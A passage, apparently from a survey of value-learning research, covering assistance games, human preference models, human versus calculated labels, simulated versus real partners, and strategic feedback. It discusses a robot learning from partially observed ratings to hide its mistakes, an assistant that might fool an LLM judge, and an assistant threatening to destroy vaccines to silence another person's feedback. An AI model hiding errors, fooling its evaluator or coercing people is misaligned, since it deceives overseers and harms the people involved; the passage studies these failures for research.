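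Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either side of these averages, so AssistanceZero was clearly better than the fine-tuned assistant but well short of the expert. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test).

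Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a detailed goal from real people's behaviour after training almost entirely in simulation. But the study was small and the task was short. The researchers had also assigned the goals, so the assistant learned which house a participant had to build rather than which house she would have liked.

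### What the large number counts

A house in this world can occupy at most 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 cells, and multiplying a few options per cell over hundreds of cells gives a number like 10⁴⁰⁰. Nearly all of these arrangements would be heaps of random blocks. The assistant never had to consider them equally likely, because it had learned from the training set that houses have foundations, level walls and roofs. Some of its most useful work, such as digging out a foundation once the person had marked the outline, required little knowledge of the particular house. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled up from choosing among a few labelled goals to filling in the details of a familiar kind of object. This is a real advance, but a narrower one than handling 10⁴⁰⁰ unrelated goals would be.

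The test houses were new, but they came from the same data set as the training houses. Nobody tested the assistant on a maze or a house with one side left open. With the open-sided house, it would probably keep trying to close the open side, and the person would have to keep breaking the blocks it placed.

In some games she can't correct the assistant at all. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a robot that helps to build one of two shapes. At one point the low shape requires the next block to go at the side, while the tall shape allows it at the side or on top. If the robot's initial probability for the low shape is b, and it assumes that the person ignores it, then after she places a block at the side the probability becomes

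b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

When b is a quarter, this is only 0.4, so the robot builds the tall shape, and nothing she can do at that point will stop it. A robot that expects her to communicate would reason that someone who wanted the tall shape would have built upwards, so it would choose correctly whatever its initial beliefs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning solves a special class of games exactly. Their result assumes that the true goal is among the candidates, which is not the case for the open-sided house.

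### Goals that change or that nobody listed

People often work out what they want as they go, whereas a blueprint stays fixed. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and later adds that it must contain no dairy. The paper's method uses a language model to propose possible goals in words, drop unlikely ones and rank the rest as the conversation continues.

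One of their tests suggests that generating candidate goals is the hardest step. On 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each, the method always ranked a correct goal first when the candidates included one, compared with 56% to 63% for asking a language model directly. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, its accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as the simpler methods. The Minecraft grid implicitly defines every possible house, but most requests have no such list of possible goals. Ma and colleagues don't claim that their method is guaranteed to find the best action, and they tested it mainly with simulated users and language-model judges. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) extends the same idea to robots that a person partly controls, where the goal may change from one subtask, such as opening an oven, to the next.

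Theoretical guarantees are possible when goals change, but they are weaker. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who play many short rounds, with a possibly different preference in each. Even with ten preferences and five actions per player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. Their algorithms learn to achieve, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best fixed pair. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists think is false.

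Even this guarantee assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round and that its behaviour doesn't influence later preferences. A shopper who learns to like whatever brand her assistant keeps buying would violate the second assumption.

### Several people, and values without a finish

When two builders have different blueprints, a broken block is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the assistant made a mistake or that one person is undoing what the other wanted. The assistant has to track a separate goal for each person, and someone has to decide how to combine them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) mentions maximising the sum of people's rewards or the reward of the worst-off person. It also shows that the game is no longer fully cooperative, because people can gain by misrepresenting what they want.

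Adding up rewards can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Suppose three people want the same house, except that one wants the door to the north, another to the east and the third to the west. Each door is a gap two blocks high. A house with no door differs from each blueprint by two blocks, or six in total. A house with a north door matches one blueprint and differs from each of the others by four blocks, or eight in total. An assistant that minimises this total will therefore build the house with no door, which nobody can enter. The problem comes partly from adding up the rewards and partly from using a reward that treats a missing door as a two-block error.

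Safety and comfort raise a different problem, because nobody finishes achieving them. A house is complete when it matches the blueprint, and at every training step the simulator can calculate exactly how far the house is from complete. AssistanceZero also learns to predict goals from thousands of simulated games in which the true goal is known. Researchers have no set of true answers to train on for a person's balance between safety and comfort, and no agreed way to score each action. They would first have to learn many people's values by some other method, which would face the ambiguities that the simulated drivers revealed.

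One response is to help people without inferring their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains assistants to increase a person's ability to bring about the changes she wants. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. However, people do not always want a greater ability to act, and when several people share a house, one person's freedom to rearrange it can reduce another's.

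Laidlaw and colleagues instead propose extending assistance games to language models. Each message would count as an action, a written task description would replace the blueprint, and a second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and would gain nothing by fooling the user, though it might still gain by fooling the judge. Researchers have begun to train assistants similarly. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant practises asking simulated users about incomplete requests before it works with real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with a language model playing the user may fail with people who behave differently from the simulated user.

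## How real people depart from the simulated people used in training

Most of the experiments described so far use simulated people. Some are raters, whose judgments a program calculates from a known reward function, and others are partners who cook or build alongside an AI agent. Researchers have compared both with real people. Real raters often judge a clip by something other than the reward collected in it. Real partners adapt to an agent in ways that simulated ones don't, and sometimes want something other than a high score.

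### What people compare when they compare two clips

Researchers who use the Bradley-Terry model usually score a clip by its total reward, known as the partial return. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is six moves away. In one clip the van makes three moves towards the destination. In another it makes three moves away and finds a coin on the last. The partial returns are −3 and −2, so the model gives a 73% probability that a person will prefer the van that drove the wrong way.

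People may instead judge how well the van drove. The regret of a clip is what the van's choices cost it compared with the best it could have done:

regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from where the clip ends)

The best total from the start is 50 − 6 = 44. The first van has lost 3 points and can still earn 47, so its regret is 0. The second has lost 2 but is nine moves from the destination and can earn only 41 more, so its regret is 5. If we use regret instead of reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of preferring the first van is 99%.

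When outcomes depend on chance, this formula scores a poor decision as good if it turns out well by luck. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins. The full definition of regret counts the purchase as a mistake because it compares each choice with the best one available before the draw. Researchers treat the simpler formula, with its sign reversed, as a separate model called the change in expected return.

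*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed the regret model and found that it fitted people's judgments better than partial return did. The study also tested each model on simulated judgments that followed that model exactly. Learning with regret still produced good behaviour more often, so its advantage does not come only from describing people better.

### Teaching people to fit the model

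In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to choose the way a preference model predicts, instead of changing the model. Participants learned a van game like the one above by playing it, then compared pairs of clips lasting up to three moves. Because the researchers had taught participants the rewards, they could calculate which clip each model predicted people would prefer.

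The researchers tried to influence the judgments in three ways. They showed one group the partial return or the regret beside each clip. They taught another group to calculate one of these figures, with practice and corrections. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows the percentage of judgments that matched each model, first for a control group and then for the group they tried to influence.

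| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Figure displayed | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Lessons | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Lessons, then a different game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Different question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

The judgments of all four control groups fit the regret model better than the partial return model, which most researchers assume. But the regret model still mispredicted more than a quarter of those judgments.

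The wording of questions had unpredictable effects. The question about decision-making did not move people towards judging by regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to get people to judge by change in expected return moved them significantly towards regret instead.

The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. The researchers excluded participants who misunderstood the game or didn't pay attention, which removed 19 of 49 in the experiment with lessons and 33 of 60 in the one with different questions. Their significance tests treat hundreds of judgments from so few people as independent, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

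Judgments that fit the model better usually led to better reward functions, but not always. After lessons in partial return, people matched that model far more often, yet the learned rewards often produced poor driving. Even raters who followed the model perfectly could not have fixed this, because the set of pairs lacked some necessary comparisons. In most pairs, both clips had three moves, so a learner could raise the reward for every move by 2, and both totals by 6, without changing the comparison. But an ordinary move would then earn a point instead of losing one, and the van would do best to drive around forever. The learned rewards improved when the researchers added 50 pairs in which one van reached its destination early, with labels calculated by computer.

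### Better evidence or a different measurement

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their interventions don't change what people value, only how they express it. The experiment gives this some support, because the researchers knew the rewards and found that the interventions usually made participants' judgments reflect them more accurately. But the researchers had taught participants those rewards only a few minutes earlier, so the experiment did not test whether the interventions would preserve values that people already held.

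Participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return. Someone who applies a rule she doubts is reporting the result of a calculation, which may not be what she prefers.

Suppose a woman is judging clips of a robot that cleans her home. She cares about whether it frightens her cat, but the scoring rules don't mention the cat. If she has learned to add points for clean floors and subtract points for broken objects, she may ignore the cat. Her judgments will then fit the model better but reveal less about what she wants.

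Giving raters no instructions doesn't produce a pure measure of their preferences either. When asked "Which path do you prefer?", one rater may judge the outcome and another the decision, and the learner can't distinguish the two. Asking everyone to ignore what happens after the clip ends makes their answers easier to compare without telling them what is good. Asking them to choose the higher score does tell them what is good, so researchers need much stronger evidence that the score covers what raters care about before giving that instruction.

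Regret is harder to judge when there are several agents. Whether a chef was right to leave an onion on the counter depends on whether her partner was going to cook it. A rater who judges decisions therefore has to predict what the partner will do, and two raters with the same values may disagree because their predictions differ.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

All these models assume that the rater knows what happened in the clip. Suppose the cleaning robot breaks a plate. It can sweep up the pieces in front of the camera or push them under a cupboard, out of its view. The owner would value the first at −2, because of the breakage and the delay, and the second at −5, because someone could step on the pieces. If she saw everything, the Bradley-Terry model would give a 95% probability that she prefers sweeping.

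But in the second clip she sees a tidy kitchen and assumes that nothing broke, an outcome she values at 0. She then prefers the robot that hid the pieces with probability 88%. Training on her judgments will make the robot hide its mistakes more often, even though it does not intend to deceive her and she answered honestly.

More raters with the same camera would make the same mistake, and their agreement would make the label look reliable. Knowing about the problem may not be enough. A rater who correctly believes that one tidy kitchen in five hides a broken plate would value an average tidy clip at −1, which is still better than −2, and would also mark down robots that broke nothing. Giving raters a second camera view would help more than improving the formula.

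Short clips can also leave out information people need to judge an agent's behavior. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, an agent trained on human judgments never got past the first level of the video game Qbert. The researchers suspected that clips of a second or two were too confusing to judge.

### Human labels and calculated labels

Most research on learning from comparisons uses labels calculated from a reward function that the researchers wrote. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested whether these labels are a fair substitute for human ones in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. For the human labels, 50 people judged each pair of clips and the majority choice was used, with 2,033 people taking part in total.

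Training ran for 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of feedback, the last at step 190,000. The table gives each policy's score as a fraction of the score from training directly on the hand-written reward. In the first comparison, both sets of labels covered the same clips, and the policies trained for 20,000 steps on a single round of feedback.

| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
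| After the first round | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Calculated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Calculated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Calculated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human labels gave better policies than the program's labels at the very start, when the figure was mostly flailing. People called many of these early pairs equal, while the program always picked a winner, even when the difference was tiny. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties explain the early advantage.

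The researchers attribute the later advantage of calculated labels to the comparisons becoming harder for people as every clip came closer to the desired behaviour. Their data make this doubtful, because agreement among raters rose during training, from about 0.1 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers acknowledge that this rise could mean the task was getting easier.

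People may have agreed on something other than the hand-written reward. The figure trained on human judgments to walk was running, since both its feet left the ground. The scores in the table come from the reward function that produced the calculated labels, so training on human judgments scores lower wherever people's idea of good walking differs from the formula.

The gap opened only after the feedback stopped, while the policies kept training against a fixed reward function. This resembles the failure of the simulated firefighters, whose policies went wrong in situations nobody had compared. A few more rounds of human feedback might have closed the gap, but the researchers didn't test this.

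Agreement was a poor guide to which labels were useful. In the first round, human and calculated labels matched for only 58% of the running pairs, yet running had the smallest difference in results. The walking score was 0.87 with pairs chosen at random, but 0.56 with only the 100 pairs on which raters agreed most. Discarding disputed comparisons as noise may remove information a project needs.

Results elsewhere vary by task. *MENTOR* (2024) reports that human and calculated labels differed 10% to 20% of the time but led to similar learning in two simulated tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human feedback beat calculated feedback in one video game, did about as well in most and was clearly worse in three. One reason was that people tried to reward steps they thought would help, which taught the agent the wrong goal. Calculated labels are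 therefore reasonable for comparing algorithms without collecting human feedback, but they don't show how well an algorithm will do with people.

### Partners who adapt

An agent can become very good at chess or Go by playing against copies of itself. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues explain why training this way is riskier when the agent has to cooperate. In one example, an agent expects to score 3 points against a competent opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, it expects to score 8 points with a competent partner, and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

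In tests using the game Overcooked, agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but much worse with a simulated person, a model trained to imitate recorded human play. Another agent, trained with a model that imitated a different set of recordings, did much better with the simulated person, although it hadn't trained with that model either.

Then 60 real people each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with a simulated person again did significantly better overall. It led in three of the five kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two. But its advantage was smaller than in simulation.

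The researchers think this is because people learn how to work with a difficult partner. After collecting a soup, the agents trained with copies of themselves kept to one route to the serving area, even when someone was standing in the way. Real people learned to move, but the simulated person couldn't, so the simulation made these agents look worse than they were. It also gave the other agent no practice with a partner who learns.

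The score doesn't show how much a person had to adapt to the agent. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. A good score could therefore mean that the agent had learned to help the person, or that the person had learned to keep out of its way.

### Partners who want something else

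Imitating people also has limits, because it can miss much of the variety in how they play. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) used the same recordings and simulated people, and measured one player's share of the onions put in pots and of the soups delivered in each game. Real players divided the work in many different ways, while the simulated players covered only a narrow part of that range. One likely reason is that a single model trained on everyone's games tends to blend their styles.

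Yu and colleagues also questioned the assumption that partners want the highest score. They designed a kitchen where onion soup and tomato soup earn the same score, but the tomatoes are farther away. Onion soup is more efficient to make, so agents trained to maximize the score learned to make only that. If a person started a tomato soup, the agents added onions, which made the soup worthless.

One method trains partners with random hidden preferences, such as liking to handle tomatoes or disliking deliveries, and then trains an agent to work with all of them. In the tomato kitchen, this agent scored 278 when paired with a program that only added tomatoes, while agents trained with three other methods scored between 16 and 23.

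In a test with 60 volunteers, only the new agent ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that someone had started filling with them. In a kitchen with a long central counter, it scored about 20 points, or one soup, more per game than its best rival. The rival was very slightly ahead with the simulated people, so researchers who tested only in simulation would have chosen the wrong agent.

Hidden preferences don't fully describe people either. The method can represent a partner who always likes tomatoes, but not one who changes her mind when she sees that the agent prefers onions. The researchers also had to list in advance the events that a partner might care about.

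### Newer tests with real partners

By November 2026, agents trained entirely with simulated partners could work well with people in unfamiliar kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained a group of partners across many randomly generated kitchens, keeping early and half-trained versions to represent less skilled players. They then trained a new agent to work with this group and to predict what would happen next, which required predicting its partner's actions.

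They had 73 people play with this agent and five others in two kitchens. This agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained specifically for them. It still achieved the highest scores, and participants rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

The researchers found that the agent's training partners behaved in less varied ways in these two kitchens than those of three rivals. Practice in many kitchens may therefore have mattered more than meeting a wide range of partners in one. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate for people who played better. But its training partners all wanted the highest score, so the study doesn't show how it would treat someone who insists on tomatoes.

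Other recent tests show why a single score is not enough to evaluate how people and AI agents work together. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people generally scored lower with AI agents than the agents did with one another, which the researchers attributed to differences in people's experience with the game. They also counted collisions per delivery and asked participants how smoothly they had worked with the agents. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people working with an AI agent tended to take over the deliveries and leave the agent to fill the pots, but the team's score stayed about the same.

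Most of these tests pair one person with one agent, but *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study with 30 participants, included teams of two people and one AI agent. In such a team, the agent could work well with one person while getting in the other's way.

### Language models as simulated people

Researchers can now ask a language model to play a participant, which is much cheaper than recruiting one. The best results come from surveys. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such simulations, covers a study of 70 survey experiments in which the effects GPT-4 predicted correlated with the effects on people at about 0.85 to 0.94.

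A high correlation means the model predicted well which effects would be larger, but it could still have overestimated all of them. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) cites tests in which language models showed more extreme effects than people did and had trouble predicting individuals. The trouble with individuals matters more for value learning, because a simulation that is right only on average can't show what a particular person wants.

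*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) notes that most research of this kind has focused on surveys. According to *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026), language models reproduce many human behaviours when the decision is clearly specified, but how well they do so in more ambiguous situations is uncertain.

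Small differences between simulated and real people can grow as an interaction continues. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) cites evidence that simulated characters can drift away from their assigned personalities over a conversation. It adds that their apparent agreement with people may come from how researchers worded the prompt.

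*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared real and simulated participants who could consult an AI assistant during a board task. In both groups, the assistant usually gave a correct answer when asked for a solution. But the simulation did not reproduce the pattern the researchers had found when people thought aloud. Simulated participants also mentioned exact board positions more often, and did several things in one message where people might do only one.

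The researchers had given the language model 14 examples of real messages, which raised its score for matching people's style from 0.88 to 0.97. So a simulated user can sound very much like a person and still use an assistant differently. For their main causal test, the researchers went back to the real conversations and changed individual messages.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) comes closest to value learning. Gröner and Chiou tested algorithms that infer a person's preferred writing style over repeated interactions, using 30 people and participants simulated by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They found signs that the model's writing and judgments were biased and lacked depth, which kept it from simulating people accurately. The people's judgments also showed signs of bias, which made them an imperfect standard for comparison.

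Developers of language models also choose between human and AI-generated comparisons for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the two work about equally well in academic studies, but that the leading companies still regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

### Simulation as a first test

Simulated participants are most useful when researchers use them to find faults in a study rather than treat their answers as findings. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that gives a draft question to simulated people from different demographic groups, then examines their reasoning to see whether they all understood it as intended. This kind of check might have warned Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues that people would read a question about one model as a question about another. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), simulated respondents expose coordination problems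 so users can change what they delegate to an assistant before it deals with real people.

Designers can easily repeat such tests after every change, and nobody suffers if an agent behaves badly. If an agent blocks a simulated chef's path in every game, its designers should find out why before asking volunteers to play with it. But they shouldn't reject an agent on this evidence alone, because Carroll and colleagues found that people could work around faults that defeated a simulated partner. They also shouldn't rely on simulation to choose between two good agents, since tests with simulated players in the central-counter kitchen didn't show which one people would do better with.

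### What a good test on people would measure

Researchers should test value learning by checking whether the learner can predict what each person will choose in a new situation. They could learn a cook's preferences in one kitchen, record a prediction for another where tomatoes are closer than onions, and only then let her play there. This would help distinguish a preference for onions from a habit of using whatever is nearest. They should report results for each person, because an average could hide complete failure for the few who prefer tomatoes.

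Participants also need to be free to pursue their own goals, because a test that asks only for a high score measures how well the agent helps with the researchers' goal. Yu and colleagues let people play freely and rank the agents before asking them to aim for a high score.

Studies that pair an agent with a person should report the score along with who did which jobs, how often each gave way, and how this changed over time. Comparing these games with ones the person plays alone and with another person would show whether the agent helps at all. In larger teams, each person should rate the agent separately.

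Studies also need enough participants to detect differences between agents. In the kitchen with the central counter, scores varied by about 27 points from game to game. If each person played one game with one agent, researchers would need roughly 29 people per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one soup, and four times as many for half a soup. They would need fewer people if everyone played with every agent, in random order. Researchers should also report how many people they excluded and show the results with them included, since an assistant sold to the public will have to work for people who misunderstood the instructions.

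## Feedback that is false or given for strategic reasons

Feedback can be false by honest mistake, as when a rater praises a tidy kitchen because she can't see the broken plate. People may also give false feedback deliberately to change what a system learns, or withhold feedback under pressure. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a case in which that pressure comes from another person's AI assistant.

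### Silencing another person's feedback

The example resembles the game with staples and paperclips, but it has two people, each with an assistant that makes two types of vaccine. Each person says which type she prefers, and each assistant then makes either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. As in the staples and paperclips game, a type-one vaccine is worth θ to a person and a type-two vaccine is worth 1 − θ, and her assistant has to infer θ. If vaccines from both assistants count, each assistant has a stake in what the other learns.

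Suppose θ is 0.8 for Maya and 0.2 for Tom. If Tom says he prefers type two, his assistant will make 90 of that type, which are worth 18 to Maya. If he says nothing, his assistant has no reason to favour either type and does best to make 50 of each, which are worth 50 to Maya. Maya's assistant can therefore gain her 32 by keeping Tom quiet. Ward and colleagues suppose that Maya's assistant can commit to destroying all the vaccines if Tom states his preference. Tom's best response is to say nothing, although this lowers the value to him of his own assistant's vaccines from 72 to 50.

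Ward (2022) proves a more general result in an informal version under the same title. If someone can make a person behave in any way, and the behaviour they choose for her doesn't depend on what she wants, her behaviour reveals nothing about her values. Even the possibility of manipulation makes behaviour harder to interpret, since an observer who can't rule out a threat can't treat Tom's silence as indifference. In practice, less information may be lost, because a manipulator rarely has complete control.

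### Assuming that people want similar things

Ward and colleagues propose a remedy called the shared value prior, an assumption built into each assistant that people's rewards are similar. In the vaccine game, the assistants assume that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18.

Fifty vaccines of each type are worth 50 to anyone. Ninety of type one are worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9. If Maya says type one and Tom says type two, her θ is above 1/2 and his is below it. If their values of θ also differ by less than 1/18, hers must be below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9, so 50 of each is better for her than 90 of type one. Maya's assistant can therefore learn about her from Tom's answer, and would lose that information by silencing him. If he agrees with her, as the assumption makes likely, his assistant will make the type she wants anyway.

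This reasoning fails when the values of θ are actually 0.8 and 0.2. Maya's assistant hears Tom disagree, concludes that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each type, although 90 of type one would be worth 72 to her. If only her assistant makes the assumption, her total falls from 90 to 68 and Tom's rises from 90 to 122. If both assistants make it, each person gets 100, so the shared mistake happens to help them both in this game. But either of them could then get 122 by switching to an assistant without the assumption. Ward and colleagues argue that developers have a selfish reason to adopt the assumption, because it gives their systems more information, but that reason disappears when people have different values of θ.

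The protection may also wear off as Maya's assistant becomes surer of what she wants, because Tom's answers become less useful to it and threatening him becomes attractive again. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Ward's version that this makes the assumption a temporary solution at best. Ward replied that he wasn't sure he endorsed it, and suggested keeping assistants uncertain for longer, perhaps by modelling preferences as changing over time. Ward and colleagues add that an assistant might interrogate Tom to extract as much information as possible. Their evidence is the worked example, which they did not test on people.

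### Exaggerating to move an average

When several people train one system, they can influence what it learns without threatening anyone. Suppose three housemates rate from 0 to 10 how thoroughly a shared robot should clean, and the robot follows the average. They really want 3, 4 and 8, and each wants the result as close as possible to her own number.

Honest ratings average 5. The housemate who wants 8 can raise the average to 5.7 by saying 10, and the one who wants 3 can lower it by saying 0. Once all three have adjusted to one another, their ratings are 0, 2 and 10, which average 4, and none of them can gain by changing only her own rating. None of these ratings is true, and a value learner would conclude that one housemate wants no cleaning at all.

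If the robot follows the median, the middle rating, honest answers give 4. If the housemate who wants 8 says 10 instead, the median is still 4. She can change it only by giving a rating below 4, which would make the result worse for her. Similarly, the housemate who wants 3 can only raise the median. Honesty is therefore best for everyone, whatever the others say.

The median doesn't depend on how far the third housemate is from the others, and would be the same if she wanted 5. Whether this makes the result worse depends on how dissatisfaction grows with distance. If it grows in proportion, the median is better, because the housemates' distances from the result add up to 5 at the median and 6 at the honest average. If being twice as far away is four times as bad, the totals are 17 and 14, so the average is better.

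People can exaggerate in demonstrations too. Because maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches average feature counts, a demonstrator can compensate for what others have shown. If one driver demonstrates 2 miles of motorway and another wants the learned policy to average 6, she can get this by demonstrating 10. Fickinger and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such demonstrations efficiently, so the difficulty of the calculation does little to prevent this exaggeration. In their earlier grid simulation, a simulated person did best by being honest when the other person had similar goals, but not when their goals were quite different.

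The median works for the housemates because they disagree along a single scale. When there is no restriction on what people may want, a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s leaves few options. If a rule doesn't involve chance and gives everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do, it must either let one person decide or limit the possible results to two. Fickinger and colleagues apply this theorem to learning from demonstrations.

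### What protection costs

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof. One estimates each rater's weights and maximises the total reward.

Their example has two raters and two actions. Suppose the first rater cares only about a delivery robot's speed and the second only about how quiet it is. Plan A scores 0.5 on both, while plan B scores 0.75 for speed and 0 for quiet. With honest feedback, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so the robot chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike quiet as much as he likes speed, his false weight cancels the second rater's true one. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the robot chooses B. The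 first rater's true score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost worthless to the group by exaggerating how much they care about a feature that matters little to anyone. But fully preventing such manipulation can also greatly reduce the group's reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable total reward for k raters. With ten raters that is 10%, however much data they supply. The proof uses Gibbard's theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one rater or always choose between the same two options. The first kind does badly if the other raters want something else, and the second does badly if both options are nearly worthless.

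They therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each rater's weights from her own comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it chooses the policy with the best result under the worst plausible estimates. Errors in the estimates can shift the median, so lying may still pay a little, but the limit on what a rater can gain shrinks in proportion to

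√(d / n)

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per rater. The corresponding limit on the loss in quality, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, is the sum of √(d / k) and k√(d / n), with the second term multiplied by a measure of coverage. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each has to answer four times as many questions to keep the second term the same.

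These guarantees also depend on another strong assumption, that a policy can set the average level of every feature independently. The robot could then be as fast and as quiet as possible at the same time. Only the sign of each weight would matter, so the median would be a majority vote on whether more of a feature is good or bad. The assumption rules out the trade-off between speed and quiet that made lying worthwhile in the example. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove these results but do not test them on people.

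### Voting on one comparison at a time

Raters who only choose between two options at a time can still lie about which one they prefer, even though they can't exaggerate on a scale. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that learning from pooled comparisons can implicitly use the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others, and that this gives raters a reason to misreport.

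Suppose 60 raters rank three options B, A, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them A, B, C, so everyone likes C least. If everyone compares every pair honestly, B wins 160 comparisons, A wins 140 and C wins none. If the 40 falsely say that they prefer C to B, B's total falls to 120 and A, the minority's favorite, comes first.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that voting separately on each choice avoids this problem if people's rewards are weighted sums of known features. One such rule answers each question as a randomly chosen rater would. Under this rule, if the 40 in the example claimed to prefer C, the only effect would be to make the system choose C over B more often, which they don't want.

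They also show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons comes close to this rule if raters always pick the option they prefer and the training questions match those the system later faces. This does not contradict the Borda example, because the system there always picks the option with the highest learned reward, whereas the one that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse chooses at random, with probabilities that reflect how the raters were split.

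A drawback of votes is that they don't measure how much people care. Suppose a night delivery benefits each of nine residents by 1 but harms the tenth by 100 through lost sleep. Each delivery leaves the group 91 worse off. If the robot follows a random resident each night, it will deliver on about 90% of nights. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from such a rule, relative to the best possible total, can be arbitrarily large.

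The rule lost only a limited fraction of the best total on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, language model responses and trolley problems. Because the researchers applied it to choices that people had already made, the test measures how much the rule would lose if everyone answered honestly. It doesn't show whether the rule would lead people to answer honestly.

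Some of the 2,387 raters of the language model responses would have been worse off under this rule than if the system had chosen by coin toss. A designer can instead guarantee everyone a minimum, which in effect gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. But people could then have a reason to exaggerate how badly a decision would affect them.

### Making lies expensive

People are less tempted to give false feedback when giving it has a downside for them. Suppose three people each show a kitchen robot how to make one meal, and the robot then makes the meal it was shown most often, breaking ties at random. The first person makes soup and the second makes salad. The third values pasta at 0.5, soup at 0.4 and salad at 0.1. If she makes pasta, the three-way tie gives her an average of 0.33. She does better to make soup, which breaks the tie and gives her 0.4.

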